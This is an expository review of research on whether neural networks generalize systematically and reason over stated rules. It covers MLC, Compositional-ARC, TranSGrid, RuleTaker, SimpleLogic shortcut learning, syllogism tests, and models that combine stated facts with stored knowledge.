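MLC changes a network's behaviour, so it does not provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Lake and Baroni's conclusion was too strong even as a claim about behaviour, because a network that was supposed to have mastered a grammar never solves a quarter of the queries in it. The results support the weaker claim that practice on constantly changing problems makes an ordinary transformer far more systematic within the range of that practice, without built-in symbols.

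### The same training with shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends MLC from strings of words to puzzles in which coloured objects move or change on a 10 × 10 grid. Each puzzle has three hidden rules, one triggered by an object's shape, one by its colour and one by the presence of a particular second object. In one puzzle, the shape rule rotates the object clockwise, the colour rule moves it one cell to the right, and the neighbour rule extends it to the left. Twelve examples show each rule alone and each pair of rules together. The network then has to produce the resulting grid when all three rules apply at once.

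Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 puzzles and tested it on 8,546 others, which combined the basic changes in ways that the training queries had not. For instance, a training query might combine a shift, a rotation and a reflection, while a test query combined a shift, a rotation and an extension. The transformer clearly beat o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did about as well as the winner of the 2024 ARC Prize, a language model with 8 billion parameters that continues training on each puzzle during the test.

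The comparison shows what specialised training can do, but it is not a fair test of the designs. The small network was trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of exactly this kind, while the three general-purpose models had only the examples in the prompt, and o3-mini ran at its low reasoning setting. All three date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The new combinations also drew on the same five kinds of change as the training puzzles, the kind of novelty that MLC had already handled best with words.

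### What such tests leave out

A network could do well on all these benchmarks and still struggle with problems where it has to find the steps itself. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, identify three common simplifications. In many tasks the parts barely affect one another, as in "walk twice and jump", which just means two walks followed by a jump. Many tests treat greater length as the main sign of a new combination. The input also often spells out what to do. A SCAN command, for example, names the actions and their order, so the network only has to interpret it.

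Their own task, TranSGrid, removes these simplifications. The network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts a row or column, swaps it with its neighbour, or rotates a 2 × 2 block. Since each move changes several cells, later moves can hide or undo the effects of earlier ones. A program carries out the network's moves and accepts any sequence that produces the second board.

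Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million board pairs whose reference solutions took one to nine moves. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set, generated in the same way as the training pairs but with solutions of up to twelve moves. It solved only 55.3% of the TranSGrid set, which they built to include moves that interact. It solved 15.8% of problems with reference solutions of nine to twelve moves, but most of those solutions are longer than any in training. Its 54.3% score on problems with solutions of five to eight moves is more informative, because those lengths are well within the training range.

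Larger networks solved many more problems. The smallest, with just under a million parameters, solved 1.4% of the problems with five to eight moves. Performance showed no sign of leveling off with size across these seven networks, although the largest was still small by the standards of language models.

Two variants of the test help locate the difficulty. In one, Qi and colleagues limited how far the moves could interfere with one another. In the other, they gave the network all the moves except the last. Either change brought the scores back to roughly the level of the ordinary test. Qi and colleagues interpret this in terms of three kinds of reasoning: deduction to track the board, induction to learn how moves interact, and abduction to infer the moves from the result. Their measures of the three are rough, but the finding does not depend on this interpretation. Questions about facts and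 rules, such as "Does a whale have a belly button?", often resemble TranSGrid more than SCAN because they do not specify which rules to use or in what order.

### Whether symbols can emerge from training

The critiques above show networks falling short of symbolic behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, by Lake, McCoy and three others, argues that when a network does show such behaviour, the behaviour can come from training alone. The paper argues that people and networks should face the same empirical tests, and that on those tests networks are now comparable to people in combining ideas, producing new ones and learning from few examples. Even with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data.

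The paper still uses logic and grammar, but to describe the problem that a mind has to solve, while networks describe how the mind approximately solves it. The networks it discusses did learn from language and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems. The paper also accepts that a newer network design does not produce systematicity by itself, even when the training data are perfectly systematic. Scale, together with the kind of practice that MLC provides, seems to help.

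McCoy and colleagues looked for the symbols inside the networks. They trained networks of four designs, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then asked whether a simple formula could replace the network's own encoding of a list. The formula is a version of Smolensky's scheme for combining roles with their fillers:

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here each *f*ᵢ is a vector for a letter and each *r*ᵢ a vector for its position, or role. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the total to fit the network's coordinates. McCoy and colleagues fitted all these numbers to a trained network, replaced the network's encoding with the formula's output, and let the rest of the network finish the task. With positions counted from both ends of the list, the network still answered correctly more than 99% of the time on average for eleven of the twelve pairings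 of design and task, and 97.3% of the time for the twelfth.

The formula also let the researchers edit a list inside a network. Given W, X, C, a network trained to reverse lists outputs C, X, W. The researchers subtracted the formula's term for "C in third place" from the encoding and added the term for "D in third place", and the network output D, X, W. Such edits almost always worked in the networks that encode a whole list as one vector. McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven pre-trained language models.

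This is probably the research that Yale University publicised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) does not name a paper, but it reports that McCoy compared symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, where a pattern appears only from a distance.

If networks encode lists and sentences in such an orderly way, their failures on SCAN and COGS need explaining. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build the orderly code only for combinations it has met. Their own letter networks could meet any letter in any position during training. Their example is word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word and whose vectors roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however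 regular the other vectors were. The same could be true of "hedgehog" as an object if the network had never met it in that role. This is only a thought experiment so far, and McCoy and colleagues leave the question of whether it applies to transformers to future work.

McCoy and colleagues take an intermediate position on the old question of whether a systematic network merely implements a symbol system. They hold that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them, a view Smolensky called limitivism. As evidence, they note that their edits to the language model GPT-OSS had the intended effect only about 90% of the time. But the researchers chose the list of positions by hand, so some failures may come from a poor choice. They also have not yet shown how training produces the structure, so Goodale and Mascarenhas can still object that nothing guarantees it will appear in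 the next network.

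## Language models fine-tuned on written rules and facts

Pre-trained language models have learned a lot of English, so researchers can give them facts and rules as ordinary sentences instead of teaching them an invented language. Since 2020, several teams have fine-tuned such models on large sets of computer-generated logic problems and tested them on new ones. The scores were often close to 100%, and much of the later research is about what those scores mean.

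### RuleTaker

Clark and colleagues gave the name RuleTaker to the models in their 2020 study, and researchers also use it for the problems. A generator creates each problem by choosing a few names and attributes ("Bob", "rough"), or a few animals and relations ("the cat", "chases"), and combining them at random into up to 16 facts and 9 rules. A conventional reasoning program then derives everything that follows from them. The generator uses these conclusions as true statements, and uses negated conclusions or statements that have no proof as false ones. Templates turn the facts, rules and statements into simple English. RoBERTa receives the facts, the rules and one statement, but never a proof, and must classify the statement as true or false.

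The problems use the closed-world assumption, so the condition "Bob is not big" in a rule holds if nothing proves that Bob is big. Logicians call this negation as failure. The generator discards sets of rules in which such negation would lead to loops. This convention can clash with common sense. Given only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", the correct conclusion under this convention is that the car isn't working, because nothing proves that it has gas.

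In one problem, the text states that the rabbit eats the bald eagle, and the question is whether the rabbit likes the cat. Under one rule, anything that eats the bald eagle but does not eat the rabbit is furry. Under another, anything furry likes the cat. No fact or rule shows that the rabbit eats itself, so the "not" condition holds, the rabbit is furry, and it likes the cat. This proof has depth 2 because it chains two rules.

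After training on problems of depth 0 to 3, RoBERTa judged 99.3% of new statements at those depths correctly. It also scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5, though its training included no problems that deep. It generalized this well only because its training problems were already fairly deep. A model trained up to depth 2 scored 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5. A model trained only to look up stated facts scored about 11% at depth 5, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to label every statement false unless it appeared in the text, and most of the deepest statements are true.

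Clark and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers depended on the right sentences. They took true statements from problems without "not" and deleted one sentence of the problem at a time. When the proof didn't need the deleted sentence, the model's answer stayed "true" more than 99% of the time. When the proof did need it, the answer changed to "false" only 81% of the time. So in about a fifth of those cases, the model still answered "true" when the conclusion no longer followed, a failure that its 99% accuracy on ordinary questions had not revealed.

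The models also handled some problems written by people, which used words absent from the training problems. They were nearly perfect on a classic puzzle about which birds can fly. On the largest set of rules about electrical circuits, however, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while a model trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors made by the models trained on deeper problems involved a kind of question that the generator had rarely produced. The best model scored only 66.6% on paraphrases by crowdworkers, but adding other paraphrases to the training set raised this to 98.8%.

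### Training a model to write the proof

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to write a proof, which people can check, and then the answer. Their main models, trained from scratch, had only about 3 million parameters. They also fine-tuned the pre-trained GPT-2 in a side experiment.

The questions concern family relations. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Gregorio's sister, and the question is how Florence is related to Betty. A forward proof starts from the facts, concludes that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, and from this concludes that Florence is Betty's granddaughter. A backward proof has the same steps in reverse order, so it opens with the answer and then justifies it. Gontier and colleagues also used long proofs, which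 combine facts in every possible way until they reach the answer.

Gontier and colleagues trained the models on stories with two, four or six facts and tested them on stories with two to ten. When the stories used template sentences, most models handled three and five facts well, but none could handle more than six. Models gave better answers with backward proofs than with forward proofs, even though they made mistakes more often when writing backward ones. Gontier and colleagues suggest that a model can copy its answer from the start of a backward proof, even if the justification that follows is wrong. Long proofs were easier to write than short ones, perhaps because they follow a fixed procedure, and they also tended to lead to better answers.

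On template stories, models that wrote no proof tended to do best. This is consistent with the theoretical result that written steps extend what a transformer can compute, because that result assumes the steps are correct, and these models rarely wrote a valid proof for a story length they had not trained on. Even when the input included a correct proof and the models only had to copy the answer from it, they still did poorly on the longer stories. This is probably because they had learned to rely on the answer appearing at certain positions in the text.

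Pre-trained GPT-2 did somewhat better after fine-tuning than the same network trained from scratch, but the gain was negligible with short forward proofs. Imitating proofs of a few fixed lengths did not teach these small networks a procedure that works at other lengths, but this does not show that written steps are useless for reasoning.

### Attacks on a 99% accurate model

A more direct way to find weaknesses is to train a second network to search for them. In logic problems, replacing a word with a synonym often changes the right answer. For example, changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" can break a proof that uses a rule about smart people. The usual attacks on language models make such swaps but assume that the right answer stays the same. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) tested two of these attacks on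 a RuleTaker model. They appeared to fool it 81% and 84% of the time, but after a symbolic solver recomputed the right answers, the true rates were 22% and 10%.

Their own attacker could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that had other facts as its conditions. The solver recomputed the answer after every edit. In one successful attack, the attacker replaced "Dave is big" with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" and deleted the facts that Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. Nothing then proved that Dave is big, but the model still answered that he was.

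With one try per problem, the attacker fooled the 99.3% accurate model 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for random edits. With sixteen tries, it succeeded about 47% of the time. It never succeeded on statements that matched no fact and no rule's conclusion, but it succeeded 47.4% of the time when the proof used three or more sentences. Gaskell and colleagues found that the model was often fooled when the queried statement appeared as one of a rule's conditions, as if the mention counted as evidence. The model also often failed to change its answer when a fact at the far end of a long proof was deleted.

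Further training on the successful attacks raised the model's accuracy on attacked problems from 71.4% to 96.9%. This repaired the weaknesses the attacker had found, but the attacker could make only three kinds of edit. Gaskell and colleagues also noticed errors with words such as "someone" and "they", which the attacker could not exploit with any of those edits.

### The SimpleLogic paradox

The clearest negative result comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022). They questioned earlier claims, including those from the RuleTaker and Leap-Of-Thought studies, that networks can learn to reproduce correct reasoning. Clark and colleagues, though, had left open whether their models were really reasoning. Zhang and colleagues looked for a test that would settle whether BERT, an earlier model much like RoBERTa, was really reasoning.

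Their problems, called SimpleLogic, are easier than RuleTaker's in several ways. Each involves one person, Alice, and 5 to 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150. Every rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The problems don't use "not", vary the wording or require outside knowledge. Proofs chain at most six rules.

BERT can solve every such problem with suitable parameters, and Zhang and colleagues proved this by writing the parameters down. The first layer encodes each rule as a vector that identifies its conditions and conclusion and records whether each has been proved. In the next layer, attention checks whether each condition matches a statement that is already proved. If all of a rule's conditions do, the layer marks its conclusion as proved. Every later layer repeats this, so a model with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 steps of inference.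 When they ran a 12-layer BERT with these parameters, it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary BERT models on example problems. Picking problems uniformly at random would not work, because more than 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore used two other methods, each of which can produce every SimpleLogic problem. In the "rules first" method, a program chooses facts and rules at random and works out whether the queried adjective is provable. In the "answers first" method, it decides which adjectives will be true and then chooses facts and rules that fit. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps a problem needs.

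| Training problems | Test problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
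| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

A model that had learned the correct procedure would do equally well on every row, because the rules of logic do not depend on how someone generated the problem. Even a model trained on both kinds of problem lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method.

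The cause is shortcuts, statistical regularities that let a model answer test questions correctly without doing the inference the test is meant to measure. One shortcut is the number of rules. In SimpleLogic, adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never make an old one unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. Among rules-first problems, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

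Suppose a problem has 80 rules, and the question is whether Alice is happy. A network that counts the rules and answers "true" will be right 92.7% of the time on rules-first problems. It will be wrong when, for instance, no fact mentions "happy" and no rule concludes that someone is happy, but such cases are rare in its training set, so training does little to correct the error. The same guess fails more often on problems from another source, where the number of rules is related to the answer differently.

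To show that BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first set, in which that number no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The model trained on the original set scored 88.3% on the balanced set's six-step problems, down from 95.5% on the original ones. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing one shortcut helped but left a large gap.

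It is impractical to remove every feature that helps predict the answer. If a fraction *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", a balanced set can keep only a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of those problems, so the generator has to make at least 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are "true", so the generator has to make about 5.5 times as many. If the average length of the rules also falls in a certain narrow range, the share is 97.5% and the factor is 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, the share is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6. The number of other such features is unknown.

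Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is right if reasoning means the general procedure, but the model trained on rules-first problems may well have learned to follow short chains and to guess at longer ones, since it still scored 99.3% on two-step answers-first problems. The evidence is weaker for the model trained on answers-first problems, whose score fell from 99.9% to 53.0% at the same depth.

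Tests designed for newer models also contain shortcuts. *JustLogic* (2025) tests deduction with the answers "true", "false" and "uncertain", and a crude rule scores 71.8% on it. The rule answers "uncertain" if the queried statement does not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise uses the negation phrases to choose between "true" and "false".

### Why training finds the shortcut

The SimpleLogic result shows that a network can learn a shortcut instead of a procedure it could represent, but it doesn't explain why training produces the shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using the simpler task of deciding which points in a graph are connected through its links. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on random graphs with 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs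 but almost always failed on a graph made of two separate chains.

The models had learned to call two points connected if both had many links. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can follow paths of at most 3*ᴸ* links. On longer paths, following links gives the wrong answer, but counting each point's links often gives the right one, so training on those examples favours counting. When they removed graphs with these longer paths from the training set, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned to follow paths.

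This remedy may not carry over to SimpleLogic. No problem there needs more than six steps and the constructed BERT handles ten, so BERT could in principle solve every training problem, but it still learned shortcuts. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the right training examples also taught transformers to search a graph, but learning became harder as the graphs grew, and bigger models did not help.

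Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, reproduced the pattern in BERT on SimpleLogic. They then fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained model that can generate text, to write a whole proof before its answer, but the problem remained. After training on rules-first problems, BART scored 75.2% on answers-first problems, while BERT, which gave only the answer, scored 84.7%.

Enström and colleagues trained BART to name only the next applicable rule instead of writing a whole proof. A symbolic program applied that rule, added the conclusion to the text and prompted BART for the next one. Accuracy was above 99.8% for every combination of training and test problems. Knowing the number of rules in a problem helps little in choosing which one to apply next, so a network trained this way gains little from counting them. However, the system differs from the whole-proof model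 both in working one step at a time and in using a symbolic program, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. A few errors came from pre-training, as when BART wrote "courageous" in a rule that said "fearless".

### From long chains to short ones

Most of these tests measure whether a model can generalize from short proofs to longer ones. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2026), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, also tested whether models can generalize from longer proofs to shorter ones. A model that can infer "all a are d" from "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d" should also be able to infer "all a are c" from "all a are b, all b are c".

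Vargas Guzmán and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base, a small model from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They wanted the models to assist a symbolic prover, but their tests also measure how well the models generalise by themselves. The problems use syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements of the forms "all", "no", "some" and "some are not". Each problem lists about 40 such statements about invented words and a conclusion that follows from some of them. In the premise selection task, the model has to pick out the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion.

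This system has seven types of syllogism. In the table, a → b stands for a chain of one or more "all" statements leading from a to b, and every category has at least one member. For each type, the researchers left either the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths out of the training set. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on those lengths, first for a model trained on them and then for one that was not.

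| Premises | Conclusion | FLAN-T5, short | FLAN-T5, long | GPT-4o-mini, short | GPT-4o-mini, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. a → b, c → d, some a are not d | Some b are not c | 96, 35 | 58, 59 | 91, 20 | 54, 52 |
| 2. a → b | All a are b | 100, 99 | 97, 96 | 100, 89 | 98, 97 |
| 3. a → b, c → d, a → e, no d are e | Some b are not c | 96, 88 | 61, 66 | 98, 87 | 67, 68 |
| 4. a → b, a → c | Some b are c | 100, 87 | 77, 74 | 99, 76 | 81, 78 |
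| 5. a → b, c → d, e → f, some a are e, no d are f | Some b are not c | 71, 49 | 65, 69 | 93, 93 | 70, 68 |
| 6. a → b, c → d, no b are d | No a are c | 99, 90 | 84, 88 | 100, 92 | 94, 92 |
| 7. a → b, c → d, some a are c | Some b are d | 100, 77 | 76, 80 | 99, 71 | 86, 86 |
| All types | | 99, 84 | 79, 80 | 98, 76 | 83, 82 |

Leaving long chains out of training made almost no difference, while leaving out short ones lowered FLAN-T5's score by 15 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 22. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models can build longer inferences out of short ones but struggle to break long inferences down. The larger drop on short problems supports this, but the scores don't show that short inferences are harder, since FLAN-T5 got 84% of the unfamiliar short problems right and 80% of the unfamiliar long ones. Long problems were difficult even for models that had trained on them.

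Some of the loss also comes from tendencies learned in training. GPT-4o-mini often selected all the necessary premises but added about five more. It was trained only on long proofs, so it may have learned that proofs are long. These answers still contain a proof, and counting them as correct raises the model's score on unfamiliar short problems by 9 points overall and by 26 points at the shortest lengths.

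The results for type 1 support the same conclusion. In a second task, the model had to supply the statement needed for a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the conclusion is false and shows that this contradicts the premises. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% on unfamiliar short problems of type 1 in this task, compared with 20% in premise selection. The arguments had the same logical form in both tasks, so logical form cannot by itself explain the failure. FLAN-T5 did badly on type 1 in both tasks.

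A more serious fault is that the models, when wrong, were often not reasoning from the facts they were given. In every premise selection experiment, leaving aside answers that only had unnecessary premises, at least 65% of the wrong answers contained a premise that the model had invented instead of taking it from the list. For example, a model might confuse type 1 with type 3, which has the same kind of conclusion, and supply the "no d are e" that type 3 would have required.

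### What fine-tuning can show about a pre-trained model

A fine-tuned model may have learned its ability during fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues tested this by replacing each word in the RuleTaker problems with a randomly chosen one, using the same replacement every time, so that the sentences no longer made sense as English. RoBERTa still learned to answer 83.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 99.3% in normal English. An older type of network without RoBERTa's pre-training reached 84.2% on the normal version. Pre-training clearly made the task easier, but a network can learn to answer most of the questions without using the meanings of the words.

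Failure after fine-tuning is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't prove that the pre-trained model lacks the ability. SimpleLogic shows what BERT learned from a large set of true-or-false answers, but using the same model or data differently can give different results. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a model fine-tuned on simple syllogisms did somewhat better than chance on the conclusions that followed. It did much better when the same material was in its input instead.

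Newer training methods have also had better results. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on computer-generated questions about fictional facts, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The models then did significantly better on questions about the real world. The fictional facts couldn't have supplied those answers, so the training must have improved a more general skill, which Kabra and colleagues identify as combining pieces of knowledge.

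Evidence from written steps is more mixed. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) credits models fine-tuned on worked solutions with genuine logical reasoning, because they did well on other logic tests and lost only about 10% on problems longer than any in training. But in the same study, only 40.9% of one fine-tuned Llama model's solutions were valid at every step.

Fine-tuning can also make a model apply rules where it shouldn't. From "Anna is in Paris or in France" and "Anna is not in France", the usual rule for "or" yields "Anna is in Paris", which a reader would reject because Paris is in France. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) tested a Llama model on problems like this one, where the meaning of the words rules out the conclusion. Fine-tuning on propositional logic had made the model better at ordinary problems but substantially worse at these.

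To learn what a pre-trained model can do by itself, researchers have to test it without training it on the task first. Bao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Such tests still don't fully separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training, because the companies that make these models may have trained them on similar puzzles.

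## Teaching a model to combine stated facts with stored knowledge

RuleTaker and SimpleLogic problems state every fact that a proof needs, but the whale question omits one, which the model must recall. Talmor and colleagues built a training set to teach RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, to combine stated and stored facts. They hoped that users could correct a model with a single sentence, and this was a step towards that.

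### Building the examples

A program built the examples from ConceptNet and WordNet, two public databases of everyday facts and word meanings. For a true hypothesis, it picked a link (a whale is a mammal) and a property of the wider class (a mammal has a belly button), and derived that a whale has a belly button. It then added four distractors, which resemble the needed facts but don't help:

- a similar sentence about another class (a fish does not have a belly button)
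- a sentence that rules out a link to that class (a whale is not a fish)
- some other fact about whales
- an unrelated sentence with the same relation as the hypothesis.

To make a false hypothesis, the program started from the sentence about fish. A salmon is a fish, so "a salmon has a belly button" is false, and the sentence about mammals served as the distractor. Half of the hypotheses were true. The training set had 30,906 examples, and the 1,289 test examples used subjects and objects that did not appear in the training set.

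In half of the training examples, the program deleted the link and the sentence that ruled out the other class. Without this step, the model answered "false" whenever the link was missing. A model trained only on complete sets of facts can treat any missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption) and never needs its stored facts. The fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to treat missing facts as well as a pattern of inference.

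### Accuracy with and without the link

Talmor and colleagues tested each model in three ways: with the hypothesis alone, with all the needed facts stated, and with all of them stated except the linking fact, which the model had to recall. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training examples | Test questions | Hypothesis alone | All facts stated | Link left to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
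| RoBERTa | Kinds of things | Kinds of things | 65.2 | 99.7 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa | Kinds of things | Parts of things | 70.8 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa | RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | Kinds of things | 65.4 | 98.4 | 79.1 |
| ESIM | Kinds of things | Kinds of things | 61.3 | 79.8 | 76.1 |

The score of 88.8% shows that RoBERTa could usually apply a rule through a link that was not in its input. It also handled a pattern that was not in its training, in which a whole has the parts of its parts. For example, hands have cells and cells have atoms, so hands have atoms. The model in the third row was trained on RuleTaker problems and on yes-or-no questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?". Neither set requires combining a stated rule with a stored fact, but the stated rules still raised the model's score by almost 14 points.

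ESIM is an older kind of network that starts from a fixed vector for each word, without RoBERTa's pre-training. Its 76.1% suggests that loose word associations could explain some of these scores. The input usually contains one sentence about mammals and one about fish, and the model has to choose which applies. Associating "salmon" with "fish" may be enough to do that.

### Answers that follow from the model's beliefs

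RoBERTa's errors provide better evidence of inference. Talmor and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model each link alone as a hypothesis, such as "a whale is a mammal", and treated its answer as its belief. They then grouped the test questions by whether the model had the correct beliefs needed to answer them.

The model might also have already learned whether whales have belly buttons, so Talmor and colleagues repeated the test with invented properties. In one problem, the model is told that anything that often has wings is a "group-1" and must decide whether a toucan is a group-1, so it has to supply the fact that toucans have wings. The table gives accuracy in percent on both versions.

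| Beliefs needed for the answer | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| Some wrong | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| All wrong | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| All questions | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| All questions, with wrong beliefs corrected in the input | 98.3 | 94.1 |

The model's 13.0% accuracy is well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. A model that believes whales are fish should conclude that they have no belly buttons, and this model tended to reason that way. Most of these wrong answers were valid inferences from false beliefs. Correcting the beliefs in the input removed most of the errors. On the real properties, 17% of the beliefs needed correction.

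The belief analysis is stronger evidence of reasoning than the accuracy, at least for inferences of this one short form. The SimpleLogic results of Zhang and colleagues show that 99.7% accuracy on problems from one generator proves little. A shortcut such as counting sentences, however, would not make the model's answer depend on whether it believes a whale is a fish.

### Counting members

The second skill was counting. For example, the model might be told that The Beatles has four members, given some of their names, and asked whether Ringo Starr is a member. If the text names four others, the answer is "false", because all four places are taken. If it names fewer, the model has to use its stored knowledge of the band.

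When every place was filled, RoBERTa answered 99.7% of the questions correctly. When some places were open, it scored 73%, compared with 64.1% when it saw only the hypothesis. Deleting the sentence that gave the total lowered the 73% score to 64.4%, so the model was using the total. In an earlier version without distractors, the model had learned to count sentences regardless of what they were about.

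The model also counted false members. When the input listed Mick Jagger among the four Beatles, it rejected any further member. This conclusion follows from the stated facts, and controllable reasoning requires a model to follow its premises. It also means the model did not check the user's sentences against its own knowledge, so one mistaken sentence could make it deny a fact it had stored correctly. Talmor and colleagues warned that users could spread false information this way and that someone would have to monitor what users taught the model.

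### Problems that mix skills

Talmor and colleagues also wrote 185 problems by hand, choosing hypotheses that RoBERTa got wrong without the supporting facts. Many of the problems required two skills at once, such as comparing sizes and recognising what kind of thing something is. A model trained on a mixture of RuleTaker, Twenty Questions, the kinds-of-things examples and the counting examples answered 85.4% correctly, while models trained on only some of these sets scored between 62.7% and 73.5%.

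None of the four sets contained problems that combined their skills, so the model first combined the skills in the test. It scored 84% on problems that required both counting and stored facts about kinds. A model trained without the kinds-of-things examples scored 88% on the same problems, but there were so few of them that the gap is probably only one or two questions.

In a related test, the hypothesis might be that John can live up to 80 years. The input states that humans can live longer than horses and that horses can live up to 30 years. The model has to supply the fact that John is human. Stating the facts raised accuracy from 50% to 90%.

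These results come from a model that is small by present standards, and almost all the sentences came from templates. The answers were only "true" or "false", so a model never had to output the missing link or an answer such as "I don't know". The useful rule was also always in the input, whereas a deployed system would have to retrieve the user's correction from among many others, possibly months later.

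### Storing corrections outside the model

Two of Talmor's co-authors, Oyvind Tafjord and Peter Clark, worked on two systems that store such sentences for later use. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) adds an external memory to a question-answering model called Macaw to record its answers to simple statements about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones it accepted included "A poodle is a bathroom".

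BeliefBank uses two methods to repair such answers. It adds three earlier answers to each new question as context. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but answered that they don't when the input included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. BeliefBank also uses a separate program, called a constraint solver, to check all the answers against 2,612 rules that the researchers supplied. Each rule and each answer has a weight, and the solver changes answers to minimize the total weight of broken rules and changed answers. Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted many other answers, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

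Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which falls when the model accepts false statements or rejects true ones, and consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy. Using the solver and context together raised F1 from 69.3 to 86.6 and consistency from 72.5% to 97.0%. Context alone raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81.0%. The solver alone raised them to 85.8 and 96.0%, so most of the improvement came from conventional logic software.

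Both methods could also spread errors. After the wrong answer "A poodle is not a mammal" entered the context, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog. The solver once marked "A rat is a cat" as true because rats catch mice, have tails and share several other features with cats.

In a brief test of human correction, a person corrected all the bad beliefs, an average of six, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised both final scores by 2 points beyond the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves. The solver used the researchers' rules to update other beliefs after the corrections, so the test shows little about the model's own ability to draw those conclusions.

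*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) came closer to the original hope. Its system, TeachMe, justifies each answer with a short argument that a user can correct. In one conversation, TeachMe's argument was that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe's next argument included this correction but added that magnets attract copper. After the user rejected that too, TeachMe gave the right answer, and it later applied the stored correction to a question about a copper pan.

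For each new question, TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question and adds them to the input. The model never changes. In a simulation, the researchers added to this memory the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on new questions from a school-science test rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The same model scored 75.2% when it answered directly, without building arguments, so TeachMe's net gain over direct answering was 1.8 points.

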